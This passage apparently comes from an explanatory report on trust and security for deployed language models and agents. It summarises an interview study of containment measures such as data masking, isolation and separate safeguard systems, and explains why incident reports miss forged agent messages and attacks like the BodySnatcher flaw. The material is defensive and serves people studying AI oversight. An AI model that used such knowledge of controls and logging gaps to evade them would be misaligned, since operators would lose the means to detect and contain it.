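- Some rely on staged testing and risk analysis.
- Some accept a certain rate of error and watch for changes in it.
- Some treat the model as untrusted and put their trust in the architecture around it.

The last approach, which the study calls containment-based trust, is the closest to isolated modules. The clearest example came from the head of a government's digital services, which handle personal data for millions of citizens. His team had few formal policies on AI but one firm rule, that other software must mask all personal data before it reaches the model. A hijacked model can't reveal data it never received, so this protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

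A telecommunications architect argued that one AI system should write the code and a separate one should write its safeguards, just as developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. An interviewee from a defence company kept factual data in a conventional system and used the language model only to interpret it, so the model's wording could vary without changing the facts.

Under this approach, Bosch and colleagues list isolation, data masking, answers based on approved documents, and separation between components, but not signed messages. Although some of the 18 organisations may sign messages, the omission suggests that the interviewees thought about trust mainly in terms of what the model can see and do.

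Containment is also expensive because it can require duplicate models, separate data stores and more complex infrastructure. Organisations with less at stake often choose a cheaper approach, and many combine several approaches. An interviewee who worked on crew planning for airlines preferred to keep measuring outcomes, since his customers had relied for decades on planning software whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

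The study shows how experienced people think about the problem, but it can't show how common each approach is, because the researchers chose participants for variety and found many of them through their own professional networks. They also relied on what interviewees said about their organisations and didn't test whether the containment measures worked.

### What incident reports leave uncounted

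Incident reports also can't show how often signatures and isolation prevent an attack. When B rejects a forged refund request, the evidence is a line in B's log, which the operator has little reason to publish. Suppose two companies each report no incidents for a year, but one rejected 500 forged messages and the other received none. Their public records look the same, though only the first company has evidence about whether its checks work.

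Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. An intruder who used the BodySnatcher flaw would have appeared in the records as a genuine user. Greatwood describes a similar problem with agents that use an employee's account, because the log may not show which of them acted. CISA's assessment of BodySnatcher therefore means only that nobody had reported an attack, and one may still have taken place. Companies that discover an attack may also keep it private.

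Security companies influence which cases the public hears about, and they have more reason to publish a dramatic failure in a popular product than a test in which the defences held. AppOmni and Koi both used their reports to advertise products that detect the problems they had found, though ServiceNow and Postmark confirmed the main facts. Two of the three cases come from one researcher's work on ServiceNow, so they don't show that its platform is less secure than its competitors'.

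Operators could provide better evidence by publishing how many messages their systems receive, how many they reject and why. They would also have to investigate a random sample of the accepted messages, because a count of rejections omits false messages that passed every check.
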